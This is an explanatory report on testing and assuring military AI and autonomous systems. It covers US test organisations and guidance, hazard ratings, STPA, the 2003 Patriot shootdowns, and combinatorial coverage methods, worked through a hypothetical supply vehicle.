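# Assurance of Military AI: Testing Autonomous and Cyber-Physical Systems for National Security Use

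## Assurance, testing and the systems concerned

Assurance means producing and judging the grounds for confidence that a system is fit and safe for a stated use. Armed forces have long done this for trucks, radios and aircraft, on proving grounds and with test pilots. Military AI assurance applies the same work to equipment in which software, often a model trained on data, takes over some of a soldier's observation, decisions or actions. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which reports on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the projects, including tools that pick out targets and sift surveillance. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified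 risks in using the product in operations.

A hypothetical example helps distinguish assurance from several related terms. An uncrewed vehicle carries water and ammunition to a forward position and must stop for a soldier on foot. Its cameras feed a trained model that marks people in view, and other software applies the brakes when a person is in the way.

Testing produces data. For example, a team drives the vehicle at a uniformed dummy forty times and records whether it stopped on each run and how far short. In evaluation, people judge the data, for instance by deciding whether 38 stops in 40 runs is good enough for a night resupply among tired infantry. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force, makes the same distinction between collecting data and comparing expected with actual performance.

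Verification means checking whether the engineers built what the specification describes. If the specification requires a vehicle traveling at 20 km/h to stop at least five meters short of a person, testers can check this by measuring the distance. Validation means checking whether the system suits its intended use. The vehicle could meet the stopping requirement for every standing person and still endanger soldiers lying prone beside the track, because whoever wrote the specification did not consider them. Certification is a decision by someone with the authority to make it, such as a safety board that permits the vehicle to operate below a certain speed. The decision adds no evidence about the vehicle, since a board can approve it on weak evidence or reject it despite strong evidence.

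The Institute for Defense Analyses is a non-profit research body that works for the US government. Its study *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) describes the goal of testing as assurance that a system works as advertised. Even extensive testing can provide very little assurance about conditions it did not cover. For example, forty runs in daylight on dry gravel give almost no grounds for confidence about how a vehicle will perform on a wet road at night.

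### Cyber-physical, AI-enabled and autonomous systems

The supply vehicle has three properties that other military systems have separately.

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on the physical world through hardware. A bomb-disposal robot that an engineer steers by joystick is an example, even though it contains no trained model and makes no decisions of its own. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) observes that weapons are increasingly cyber-physical, with software driving their development more than ever before.

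An AI-enabled system has at least one function that depends on an AI component, usually a trained model. A program that marks possible missile launchers in satellite photographs qualifies, even though it moves no hardware and its marks have no effect until an analyst acts on them.

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without continuous human control, with or without machine learning. Most autonomous military systems also move something, so an example that is only autonomous is harder to find. A network-defense program that follows hand-written rules and disconnects an infected computer without human approval comes close. A ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles under hand-written rules, once the crew has switched it to automatic, is autonomous and cyber-physical but has no trained model.

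These are working definitions, and the field's failure to agree on any has had practical effects. Porter and colleagues recount that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, asked acquisition programs to report whether they involved AI. No program reported that it did, although the center itself counted several hundred. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that budgetary or political worries may have contributed, but managers who don't think their program uses AI are unlikely to ask for the tests that AI requires.

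They propose looking for decisions and ignoring the label. For testing, they count as AI or autonomy anything that makes decisions within a specific task using information about its environment. They distinguish setting goals or constraints, working out the current situation, and choosing the next action. In the supply vehicle, these would be picking a route, concluding that the shape ahead is a person, and braking. This is more useful to a tester than a general definition because it shows where in the machine unexpected behavior could arise.

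### Who tests in the United States

Developmental testing takes place during design. Testers look for faults and check the product against its specification and contract, from single components up to the assembled machine. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions to judge whether it works in its mission. A developmental test of the supply vehicle might measure stopping distances on a closed track with engineers standing by. In an operational test, a transport platoon would take it down a muddy road at night, under radio jamming, with soldiers walking alongside. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires operational tests to use trained operators and a system representative of what the force will receive, in conditions that include extreme environments and the expected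 threats. Live-fire testing is a separate activity that examines how well a combat-configured system survives attack and how lethal its own weapons are.

Several bodies do this work. The program office, which manages the purchase of a system, may have its own test officials, who run developmental tests or review the contractor's data. Each military service also has test organizations. The Army has its Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy has its Operational Test and Evaluation Force, and the Air Force has one center for developmental testing and another for operational testing. These service agencies plan and carry out the operational tests.

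Two offices above the military services oversee their testing. The developmental test office (Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments) belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The under secretary approves the developmental test strategy for one class of the largest programs. For other programs he oversees, he gives an independent analysis to the official who decides on the program. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the office) independently oversees the Pentagon's operational and live-fire testing. By statute, DOT&E must approve the operational test plans of every major acquisition program. It has had less capacity to do this since the 2025 staff reductions described in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

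The Chief Digital and AI Office issues guidance and methods for testing AI and coordinates common tools with the two oversight offices, but Instruction 5000.98 does not give it authority to approve test plans. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported that the office had moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The same under secretary is therefore responsible for getting AI into the force quickly and for overseeing its developmental tests, while DOT&E is outside that reporting chain. Expertise is also scarce. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach programs the department's guidelines, had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, KJZZ reported.

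### The guidance in force

Three documents deal specifically with these systems. The binding one is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024 and sets out responsibilities and procedures for the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It requires testers to evaluate an AI model as part of the whole system, including its operators, and to keep doing so after fielding, because the model and its surroundings may both change. The manual has separate rules on test data. It focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer, and does not yet cover generative AI.

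The other two are non-binding guidebooks from the developmental test office. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) explains how government test teams can examine training data, the models developers build from it, and the systems that contain those models. Its main advice is to involve testers early, because developers keep revising a model and a tester who arrives at the end has missed most of the important choices. It also recommends that testers help write requirements that can be tested.

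The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It starts from the fact that no operator is in continuous control, so the machine has to observe, interpret, decide and act on its own throughout the mission. Responsibility for safety therefore moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. In an ordinary truck, a driver who sees a soldier step into the road makes up for many engineering oversights, but the supply vehicle has no driver to do this.

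The guidebooks differ in which systems they cover. The AI guidebook treats a program with hand-written rules as "just software", for which standard software testing is enough. The autonomy guidebook covers systems that act physically in the world, whether their rules are learned or are complex and hand-written. It therefore covers the ship's gun if the gun's rules are complex enough, but not the network-defense program or the satellite-image tool. A test team has to know what its system does before it can tell which advice applies.

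None of the available records shows a cancellation in 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's current name, still carried Manual 5000.101 in July 2026 with its original date and no recorded change. The department still cited Instruction 5000.98 as governing policy in an instruction of 15 July 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which records new policies and guides, lists the February 2025 guidebook with no successor. The log has no entry for September 2025, so it gives no evidence either way about the autonomy guidebook. The Department of War has added one related manual, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since 25 February.

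The texts may soon change. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the department planned to revise its weapon testing policies by the end of the year.

### Why a trained model is hard to test

Testers describe an experiment in terms of factors, levels and responses. Suppose a cook wants to know how long a pot of water takes to boil with and without a lid. The lid is a factor, a condition she varies. Its levels, the values she sets it to, are "on" and "off". The response, the outcome she measures, is the number of minutes until the water boils. She concludes from ten runs that the average time with the lid on is at most six minutes, using a method with a 95 percent confidence level. This means that if she repeated the whole trial many times and calculated a new limit each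 time, about 95 percent of those limits would be correct. The confidence level is not the probability that this particular limit of six minutes is correct.

The same scheme applies to weapons. Porter and colleagues list the steps: identify the tasks, the measurable outcomes, the conditions likely to affect them, and a set of test points from which to infer performance across those conditions. They argue that AI doesn't change the steps but does change how well the standard techniques for each step work. Most of the difficulty is in inferring performance from the test points.

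The supply vehicle's brake pump has a specification that gives a pressure, a temperature range and a number of cycles. Engineers understand the mechanism, so if the pump holds pressure at −30 °C and at +50 °C, they have good reason to expect that it will hold at +10 °C. They can't reason this way about the model that detects people. The vehicle as a whole has a specification ("stop for a person"), but nobody wrote down how to get from a pattern of pixels to the label "person". Developers supplied labeled images, and a training procedure adjusted the model's internal numbers until its outputs matched the labels. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook notes that a vision model may have hundreds of millions of these numbers. They are generally hard to interpret. A detector that finds a standing soldier at noon and at dusk may miss one crouching under a poncho at three in the afternoon, and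 a tester could read every line of the code without finding any sign of the problem.

Ordinary software is also too complicated to test exhaustively, as the guidebook acknowledges. But when software follows hand-written rules, a tester who finds a failure can usually trace the rule responsible and work out which other situations will trigger it. This is seldom possible with a trained model, which may react sharply to small changes in its input and whose behavior depends on its training data in complicated ways. Even the same training data can yield different models on different training runs, as the Department of Defense points out in the manual, so test results for one version do not automatically hold for the next. Some of the opacity comes instead from companies' proprietary claims, which is a problem contracts can fix. Porter and colleagues report that in several programs, such claims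 closed off systems that testers could otherwise have understood.

Nobody can list in advance every combination of weather, terrain, clothing, damage and enemy deception that the vehicle will meet in use. The National Academies say that fielded models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and to behave in unanticipated ways. They also conclude that the Air Force's traditional sequence of developmental testing, operational testing and fielding fails for AI. This sounds more drastic than the view of Porter and colleagues, but the two are compatible. The logic of an experiment, which Porter and colleagues address, still holds for AI even if a testing timetable that ends does not suit a model that developers must keep retraining as conditions change.

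Test results for a trained model therefore need to be linked to the conditions nobody tested. One method the Department of Defense recommends in the autonomy guidebook is the assurance case, a written structure with three parts. The claim is a statement of what the system will do or avoid, and under which conditions. The evidence is the test results, analyses and records that bear on the claim. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. For the supply vehicle, the argument has to show why forty runs at a dummy on a test track are a reason to expect the vehicle to stop on a road where nobody has tested it.

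## Soldier safety as a claim that can be tested

A test can refute the claim that a system is "safe for soldiers" only if its developers have specified the harm, how often it may happen and under which conditions. A system can endanger its own side in three ways, and testers have to look for each separately. It may injure people directly, for example when a supply vehicle runs over a soldier. It may mistakenly attack friendly forces or identify them as targets for a weapon. Or it may fail when soldiers depend on it, leaving them without water, ammunition or warning.

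Mistaken attacks are an old danger that doesn't require AI. According to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American fighters in March 2026, and all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suggests that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, so a pilot may have made the mistake.

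Making a vehicle safer can make it less effective. In the extreme case, a supply vehicle that never moves hits nobody, but its unit runs out of water. Engineers face a milder form of this tradeoff whenever they tune the detector. The detector scores how much each shape resembles a person, and the vehicle brakes when the score passes a threshold. Suppose engineers lower the threshold so that the detector misses one person in 2,000 instead of one in 200. The vehicle now also brakes for a bush or a shadow every 500 meters. On a 20-kilometer route that makes 40 needless stops, and at a minute each the load arrives 40 minutes late. Soldiers walking on the road are safer, but the platoon waiting for ammunition may be worse off.

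The Pentagon's definition of system safety allows for this conflict. It aims for acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost", as quoted in *System Safety* (Fairley, Pyster and Squires). A student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), analyzed the two concerns separately for ship defense, with one tree of causes for a hostile attack and another for an attack on non-hostiles. Besides its claim about stopping, the supply vehicle likewise needs a claim about delivery, for instance that it delivers its load within two hours on 95 percent of runs. Testers should check both claims on the same version with the same threshold, since otherwise a developer could pass each test with a different setting.

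### Rating a hazard

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. If the detector fails to report a person in the vehicle's path, that is a hazard, and the collision is the accident. Risk combines the severity of the accident with its probability. American programs rate risk with MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the version amended in September 2023 as the current edition. The Department of the Air Force's safety rules for a test complex, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still relied on that version in May 2026.

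*MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) divides the procedure into eight elements. Engineers document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risks, choose measures to reduce them, apply the measures and verify that they work. An official then accepts the remaining risk, and the program manages it for the rest of the system's life.

The 2012 text has four severity classes. A catastrophic accident causes death or permanent total disability. A critical one causes permanent partial disability or may put at least three people in hospital. A marginal accident costs someone at least one day's work, and a negligible one costs nobody a day. Each class also has thresholds for environmental and financial damage. For probability, the standard has verbal levels, and an appendix attaches numbers to them as examples. The matrix combines the two:

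| Probability level | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: from 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: from 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: from 1 in 1,000,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
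| Improbable: under 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, "eliminated", covers hazards that designers have removed. The risk level determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

The matrix is coarse, and the "remote" band alone spans a factor of a thousand. A rating also means little until the analyst states the unit of exposure, such as one firing, one hour, one mile or the life of one item. Suppose the vehicle hits a soldier in just under 1 in 1,000 encounters, and that a collision kills. Per encounter, the accident is "remote" and "catastrophic", which makes the risk "serious". If the vehicle meets 200 soldiers in its path during its working life, the probability of at least one death is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. Counted over the vehicle's life, the same accident is "frequent" and the risk is "high", so a more senior official has to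 sign off on it.

Engineers should first try to remove a hazard by design. If they can't, they should reduce it through design changes, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. For the supply vehicle, a lower top speed near troops ranks above a bumper switch that cuts the motor, which ranks above a horn. An order to keep off the track ranks last because it works only if tired soldiers remember it.

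### Rating software by its control

The probability column works for a brake pump because pumps wear out and engineers can count how many fail. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in it is present in every copy and causes harm whenever the triggering situation arises. Under the Department of Defense standard, engineers therefore consider how much control the software has over something dangerous, rather than its failure rate.

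Software ranks highest on the scale when it controls hazardous hardware and nothing else could detect an error and intervene in time. It ranks one level lower when an independent mechanism or an operator has time to intervene. The next three levels are software backed by several redundant safeguards, software that only supplies information for decisions that are not urgent, and software with no bearing on safety. Engineers combine the degree of control with the severity of the possible accident to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. The index determines how much analysis and testing the software must undergo, called the "level of rigor".

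The supply vehicle's braking software is in the top category if no independent device can stop the vehicle. Since a collision can kill, the software's index is 1, which requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. An independent bumper switch would move the software down one category, but the index for a catastrophic accident would still be 1. Under the procedure that the National Defense Industrial Association presented in conference slides in 2012, engineers who have not completed the required tasks assign a risk level from a table, which lists index 1 as high risk.

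This scheme stops a program from inventing a failure rate for software it has barely examined. It fits a trained model less well, because code analysis reveals little about what the detector will miss. A developer could complete every task for index 1 and still not know how often the detector misses people, which can only be learned by measuring its performance.

### Accidents without a broken part

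A traditional hazard analysis often starts with failures, such as a leaking pump, a dead camera or a computer that restarts. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when every part works as specified. The Department of Defense includes STPA among the test-planning methods in its autonomy guidebook.

The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as a soldier's death or a missed delivery. Then they draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what information comes back. In the supply vehicle, the planning software commands the brake and receives detections and wheel speed, while a remote supervisor commands the planning software and receives video. For each command, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it does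 harm, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too short or too long a time. Finally, they look for scenarios that could produce each unsafe command.

A vehicle can run over a soldier even when its camera, computer and brake all work. Suppose it correctly stops for a soldier standing on the track. Someone opens fire, the soldier drops flat, and the detector does not recognize the prone figure. The tracking software keeps a lost person in memory for two seconds and then deletes the record, as its specification requires, because engineers wanted to avoid long halts for false detections. The path now counts as clear, so the vehicle releases the brake and drives over the soldier.

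A team that drives the vehicle at a standing dummy and ends each run when the vehicle stops will never see this accident. STPA adds a test in which the dummy falls after the stop. It also adds a design constraint that the vehicle must not move again until it has confirmed that the person has left its path. Analysts can still overlook a scenario, and STPA does not provide probabilities, so the team has to measure how often the vehicle fails each test.

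### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks and shoots down missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, killing three people.

Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the official summary of the British inquiry, Patriot's software classified aircraft and missiles partly by flight profile. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad and drawn from the many types available worldwide. The descending Tornado met these criteria, so the Patriot crew's radar screen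 showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before engine start and found it working. The battery could not use the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft shared, because nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its only link to headquarters was a radio relay through a neighboring battery. The crew fired in accordance with their rules of engagement. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably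 have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The American and British accounts differ in emphasis. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the failed IFF equipment led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew were not negligent. The British board also counted the broad criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the missing codes and the airspace planning as contributory factors. The British account is more useful to a tester because, although a repaired transponder would have saved this Tornado, the next friendly aircraft with a silent fault would still have faced the same criteria and rules.

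On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala on their way back to their carrier. According to Central Command's findings, summarized in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The center ordered two missiles launched, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a faster missile. Agreement between two batteries of the same type is weak confirmation if both can make the same error for the same reason.

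The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined both cases alongside Patriot's missile defense record. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, which strongly supported the claim that it could stop such missiles. The same 30 days involved some 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, so the units may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even if the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, a rate on the border of the "improbable" band, that rate would be too high with so much exposure, because three million observations would produce about three such mistakes.

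As far as the published findings show, nobody had tested the claim that a battery would not fire on a friendly aircraft with silent IFF in airspace where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one. Parts of the problem were already known. Encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and operators had learned to trust its software. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles and lost skill at reading the wider air picture.

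The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it. Those changes matter because the Patriot crew in the Tornado case already had the authority to hold fire, but had little independent information that would have given them a reason to do so.

### The claim for the supply vehicle

The supply vehicle carries no weapon, so its main direct danger to soldiers is collision. Its stopping claim is:

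> When a soldier on foot is in the vehicle's path and first comes into clear line of sight at least 25 meters ahead, the vehicle stops before any part of it touches the soldier. It fails to do this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, under every combination of conditions in the operating envelope.

The operating envelope is the set of conditions within which the claim should hold. Here it covers an undamaged, fully loaded vehicle on a dry, level gravel road, with one soldier in its path. Within it, testers vary five factors at two levels each:

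| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | Day or night |
| Dust | Clear air or dust from another vehicle |
| Posture | Standing or prone |
| Clothing | Field uniform or camouflage poncho |
| Speed | 10 or 30 km/h |

The wording of the claim determines how to score awkward runs. If the vehicle swerves around the soldier without stopping, the run counts as a failure even though nobody is hurt. If the soldier steps out from behind a wall three meters ahead, the run is outside the claim. Excluding that run is fair to the engineers, because no brake could stop the vehicle from 30 km/h in that distance, but the unit still needs another way to protect the soldier, such as a lower speed near buildings.

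Speed matters partly because it reduces the time available to recognize a person. If the brakes take half a second to act and then slow the vehicle by 4 meters per second every second, the vehicle needs about 13 meters to stop from 30 km/h. That leaves the detector roughly 1.5 seconds to recognize a soldier first visible at 25 meters. From 10 km/h, the vehicle needs under 2.5 meters to stop, and the detector has about eight seconds.

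The claim covers "every combination" because the average failure rate can be low even when one combination is deadly. Five factors with two levels each give 32 combinations. Suppose the vehicle always stops in 31 of them but hits 3 percent of prone soldiers in ponchos on dusty nights at 30 km/h. If all combinations are equally common, the average failure rate is 0.03 ÷ 32, or just under 1 in 1,000. The vehicle would pass if the claim were about the average, even though a soldier in the worst combination has about a 1 in 33 chance of being hit.

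A test can now refute the claim. Suppose the vehicle fails to stop in 2 of 40 independent runs under one combination. If its true failure probability were 1 in 1,000, fewer than one in a thousand such series would have two or more failures. The testers would therefore have good reason to reject the claim. Even 40 successful stops, however, would be far too few to establish it.

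## Operating conditions and how much of them a test covers

The supply vehicle's stopping claim applies only inside its operating envelope, so the unit has no assurance about anything outside it. The envelope is small so far, with five factors and 32 combinations.

A unit that needs supplies in winter will want a wider envelope. Suppose the team adds five more factors: road surface (dry or wet), slope (level or downhill), load (full or empty), people in the path (one or a group) and background (open ground or bushes). Ten two-level factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Forty runs of each would total 40,960, and at ten minutes per run the vehicle would have to drive day and night for more than nine months.

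Two levels also describe most conditions only crudely. "Night" includes a full moon on snow, thick cloud, and the glare of another truck's headlights. With five levels per factor, ten factors give almost ten million combinations. The Department of Defense lists many more than ten factors in its autonomy guidebook, including humidity, sun angle, vegetation, wildlife, bystanders, and the behavior of friendly and enemy forces. It estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations. Testers can try only a tiny share of these, so they need a systematic way to choose which ones to try and to describe what they left out.

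### Covering arrays

Combinatorial testing tries every combination of a few factors at a time, rather than every combination of all the factors. The list of runs that does this is called a covering array. In a t-way covering array (t is 2 for pairs), for every set of t factors, each combination of their levels appears in at least one run.

Ministry of Testing's *Software Testers Unite* prints arrays for five two-level factors. With the supply vehicle's factors filled in, the array for pairs has six runs:

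| Run | Light | Dust | Posture | Clothing | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Prone | Uniform | 10 km/h |
| 2 | Day | Dusty | Standing | Poncho | 30 km/h |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Standing | Poncho | 10 km/h |
| 4 | Night | Dusty | Prone | Uniform | 30 km/h |
| 5 | Either | Dusty | Standing | Uniform | 10 km/h |
| 6 | Either | Clear | Prone | Poncho | 30 km/h |

The runs cover all four combinations of dust and clothing: clear air with a uniform in run 1, dust with a poncho in run 2, clear air with a poncho in run 3, and dust with a uniform in run 4. Any other two columns also include all four of their combinations. Six runs are enough because five factors can be paired in ten ways, so each run tests ten of the 40 possible pairs of levels.

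No run in the table has a prone soldier in a poncho in dust, so the six runs will miss a failure that occurs only when those three conditions coincide. The three-way array for the same factors has eleven runs, and one of them includes this combination, by day and at 10 km/h. None of the eleven has a prone soldier in a poncho on a dusty night at 30 km/h, the case that made the average failure rate misleading in the previous section. If the vehicle hits people only when all five conditions coincide, testers would have to run all 32 combinations to be sure of including that case.

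The number of runs saved grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten two-level factors have 960 three-way combinations, because there are 120 ways to choose three factors and each choice has eight combinations of levels. The software-testing periodical LogiGear Magazine prints an array that contains all 960 in 13 runs. Repeating each run 40 times would take 520 runs, compared with 40,960 for testing all 1,024 combinations of the ten factors 40 times each. A chapter titled *Combinatorial Testing* gives a larger example, in which 20 factors at five levels each have about 95 trillion combinations, but as few as 45 tests can include every two-way combination.

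Finding the smallest covering array is computationally hard, as IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* explains, so practical tools produce arrays that are nearly as small. The tools can also leave out combinations that cannot occur, such as dust rising from a soaked road. A covering array guarantees only that each combination appears at least once, so testers need a more balanced design to estimate how much each factor changes the failure rate.

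Combinatorial coverage applies the same idea to any set of tests, however they were chosen. It is the number of t-way combinations that appear in the tests divided by the number possible. Forty runs at a standing dummy in uniform, by day, in clear air and at 10 km/h include only 10 of the 40 possible pairs, so their pairwise coverage is 25 percent. A forty-first identical run would make the estimated failure rate under those conditions a little more certain but would not increase the coverage.

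### The evidence from software failures

Small arrays are useful only if failures depend on few conditions at a time. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied how many conditions had to coincide to trigger the faults in a large distributed database system. They combined their results with earlier studies from other fields and concluded that software failures result from combinations of relatively few conditions. They argued that if no fault needs more than n conditions to trigger it, testing all n-way combinations is effectively as good as exhaustive testing.

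Later data fit this pattern. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where much of this research took place, reports on its page *Our Research Program* that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved at most six interacting variables. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a web server in which a single value triggered roughly 40 percent of the failures, two values together triggered another 30 percent, and three or fewer triggered almost 90 percent. A three-way array would therefore have missed the conditions for about one failure in ten. The data also include only failures that somebody noticed and explained. A fault that needs eight conditions at once would seldom occur, and an engineer who saw it might never find the cause.

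Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limited their argument to software whose variables have a small number of distinct values and whose behavior does not depend on complex sequences of events. Even the supply vehicle's hand-written code fails the second condition. In the accident described earlier, the soldier dropped flat only after the vehicle had stopped. A team could test the vehicle with a standing dummy and a prone dummy under all 32 combinations without reproducing that order of events.

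The case for small arrays is even weaker for the detector. Hand-written software branches on explicit conditions, for example "if the speed is above 20 km/h and the dust sensor reads high, use the radar". These rules rarely involve seven variables, which helps explain why few failures depend on a combination of seven. A trained detector has no such rules, and the factors are only the tester's description of the scene. There is no known reason for its failures to depend on six or fewer of the factors the tester listed.

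Code coverage doesn't measure how many operating conditions a test covers. A test can execute every line of a detector's code on one photograph of an empty road. Tests of life-critical aviation software must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, but *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) points out that this criterion doesn't fit neural networks, where the input is what matters.

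Trying a combination once is also less likely to reveal its fault when the system uses a trained model. In ordinary software, the same inputs usually trigger the same fault. But two runs of a detector under the same listed conditions differ in thousands of unrecorded details, such as the angle of an arm or a fold in the poncho. Suppose again that the vehicle hits 3 percent of soldiers in its worst combination. A team that runs each of the 32 combinations once has complete coverage and a 97 percent chance of seeing no collision in that combination. Testers can use coverage to decide which combinations to run, but they have to repeat the runs to learn how often the vehicle fails in each one.

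### Comparing use with training

A detector's performance depends heavily on its training images, so the combinations missing from those images are an obvious place to search for failures. Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker proposed a way to count them, known as set-difference combinatorial coverage, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (2021). It compares two sets of data with each other and ignores combinations that appear in neither. When one set comes from use and the other from training, the measure is:

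> Set difference = combinations in the use data that are absent from the training data ÷ all combinations in the use data

A value of 0 means that the training data contained every combination found in use, and 1 means that they contained none. A higher value therefore means worse coverage, even though the measure has "coverage" in its name.

A small case shows how the count works. Developers have labeled thousands of images of soldiers, but by light, posture and clothing these fall into only four types:

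- day, standing, uniform
- day, prone, uniform
- night, standing, uniform
- day, standing, poncho

The training images include every level of every factor, so someone inspecting them quickly would find nothing wrong. However, they contain only nine of the 12 possible pairs of levels. They never show a prone soldier at night, a poncho at night, or a prone soldier in a poncho.

The unit then sends the vehicle out at night, and its cameras record soldiers standing in uniform and soldiers lying prone in ponchos. These two scenes contain six pairs. Three of them, the same three that the developers lacked, are absent from the training data, so the set difference is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The list of missing pairs is more useful than the number because the developers can use it to decide what to photograph. Images of prone soldiers in ponchos at night would supply all three.

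The measure doesn't count how many images show each combination, so one blurred photograph of a prone soldier at night removes that pair from the list just as ten thousand good ones would. The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. Six of the nine pairs in the training images never appear in the night recordings, so comparing the sets the other way round gives 0.67. That value is the share of training pairs this use doesn't need, and it would be just as high if the vehicle met only standing soldiers in uniform by day, which is its easiest case.

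### An experiment with rotated digits

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) checked whether missing combinations predict errors. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and then tested it on digits turned by 15 to 90 degrees, with 10,000 images at each angle. The network classified 99 percent of new upright digits correctly, but 44 percent of those turned by 45 degrees and 17 percent of those turned by 90.

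Cody and colleagues described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and a "region". To get the region, they trained a second network to compress upright images into a few numbers, plotted each image by those numbers, and divided the plot into 25 squares. Four factors give each image six pairs of values. An image counted as covered if each pair also occurred in at least one upright image.

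| Rotation | Covered images | Correct | Images not covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 90° | 6,848 | 21% | 3,152 | 9% |

At each angle, the network did much worse on images with a missing pair. Testers with a limited budget can therefore test the unfamiliar combinations first. They don't need to see inside the network, which helps a government that has bought a model without the rights to examine it. The gap depended on the exact combinations. When the researchers also counted every other image from the same region as not covered, the gap at 45 degrees shrank to 55 against 39 percent, and at 90 degrees the network did slightly worse on the covered images.

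The experiment does not support treating covered conditions as safe. The network got about half of the covered images wrong when they were rotated 45 degrees, and almost four in five at 90 degrees. Rotation was not itself one of the factors, and only the region factor reflected it, indirectly. In early trials without the region, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. They could add a factor that responded to rotation because they knew they would rotate the images, but a test team often doesn't know what will change in the field.

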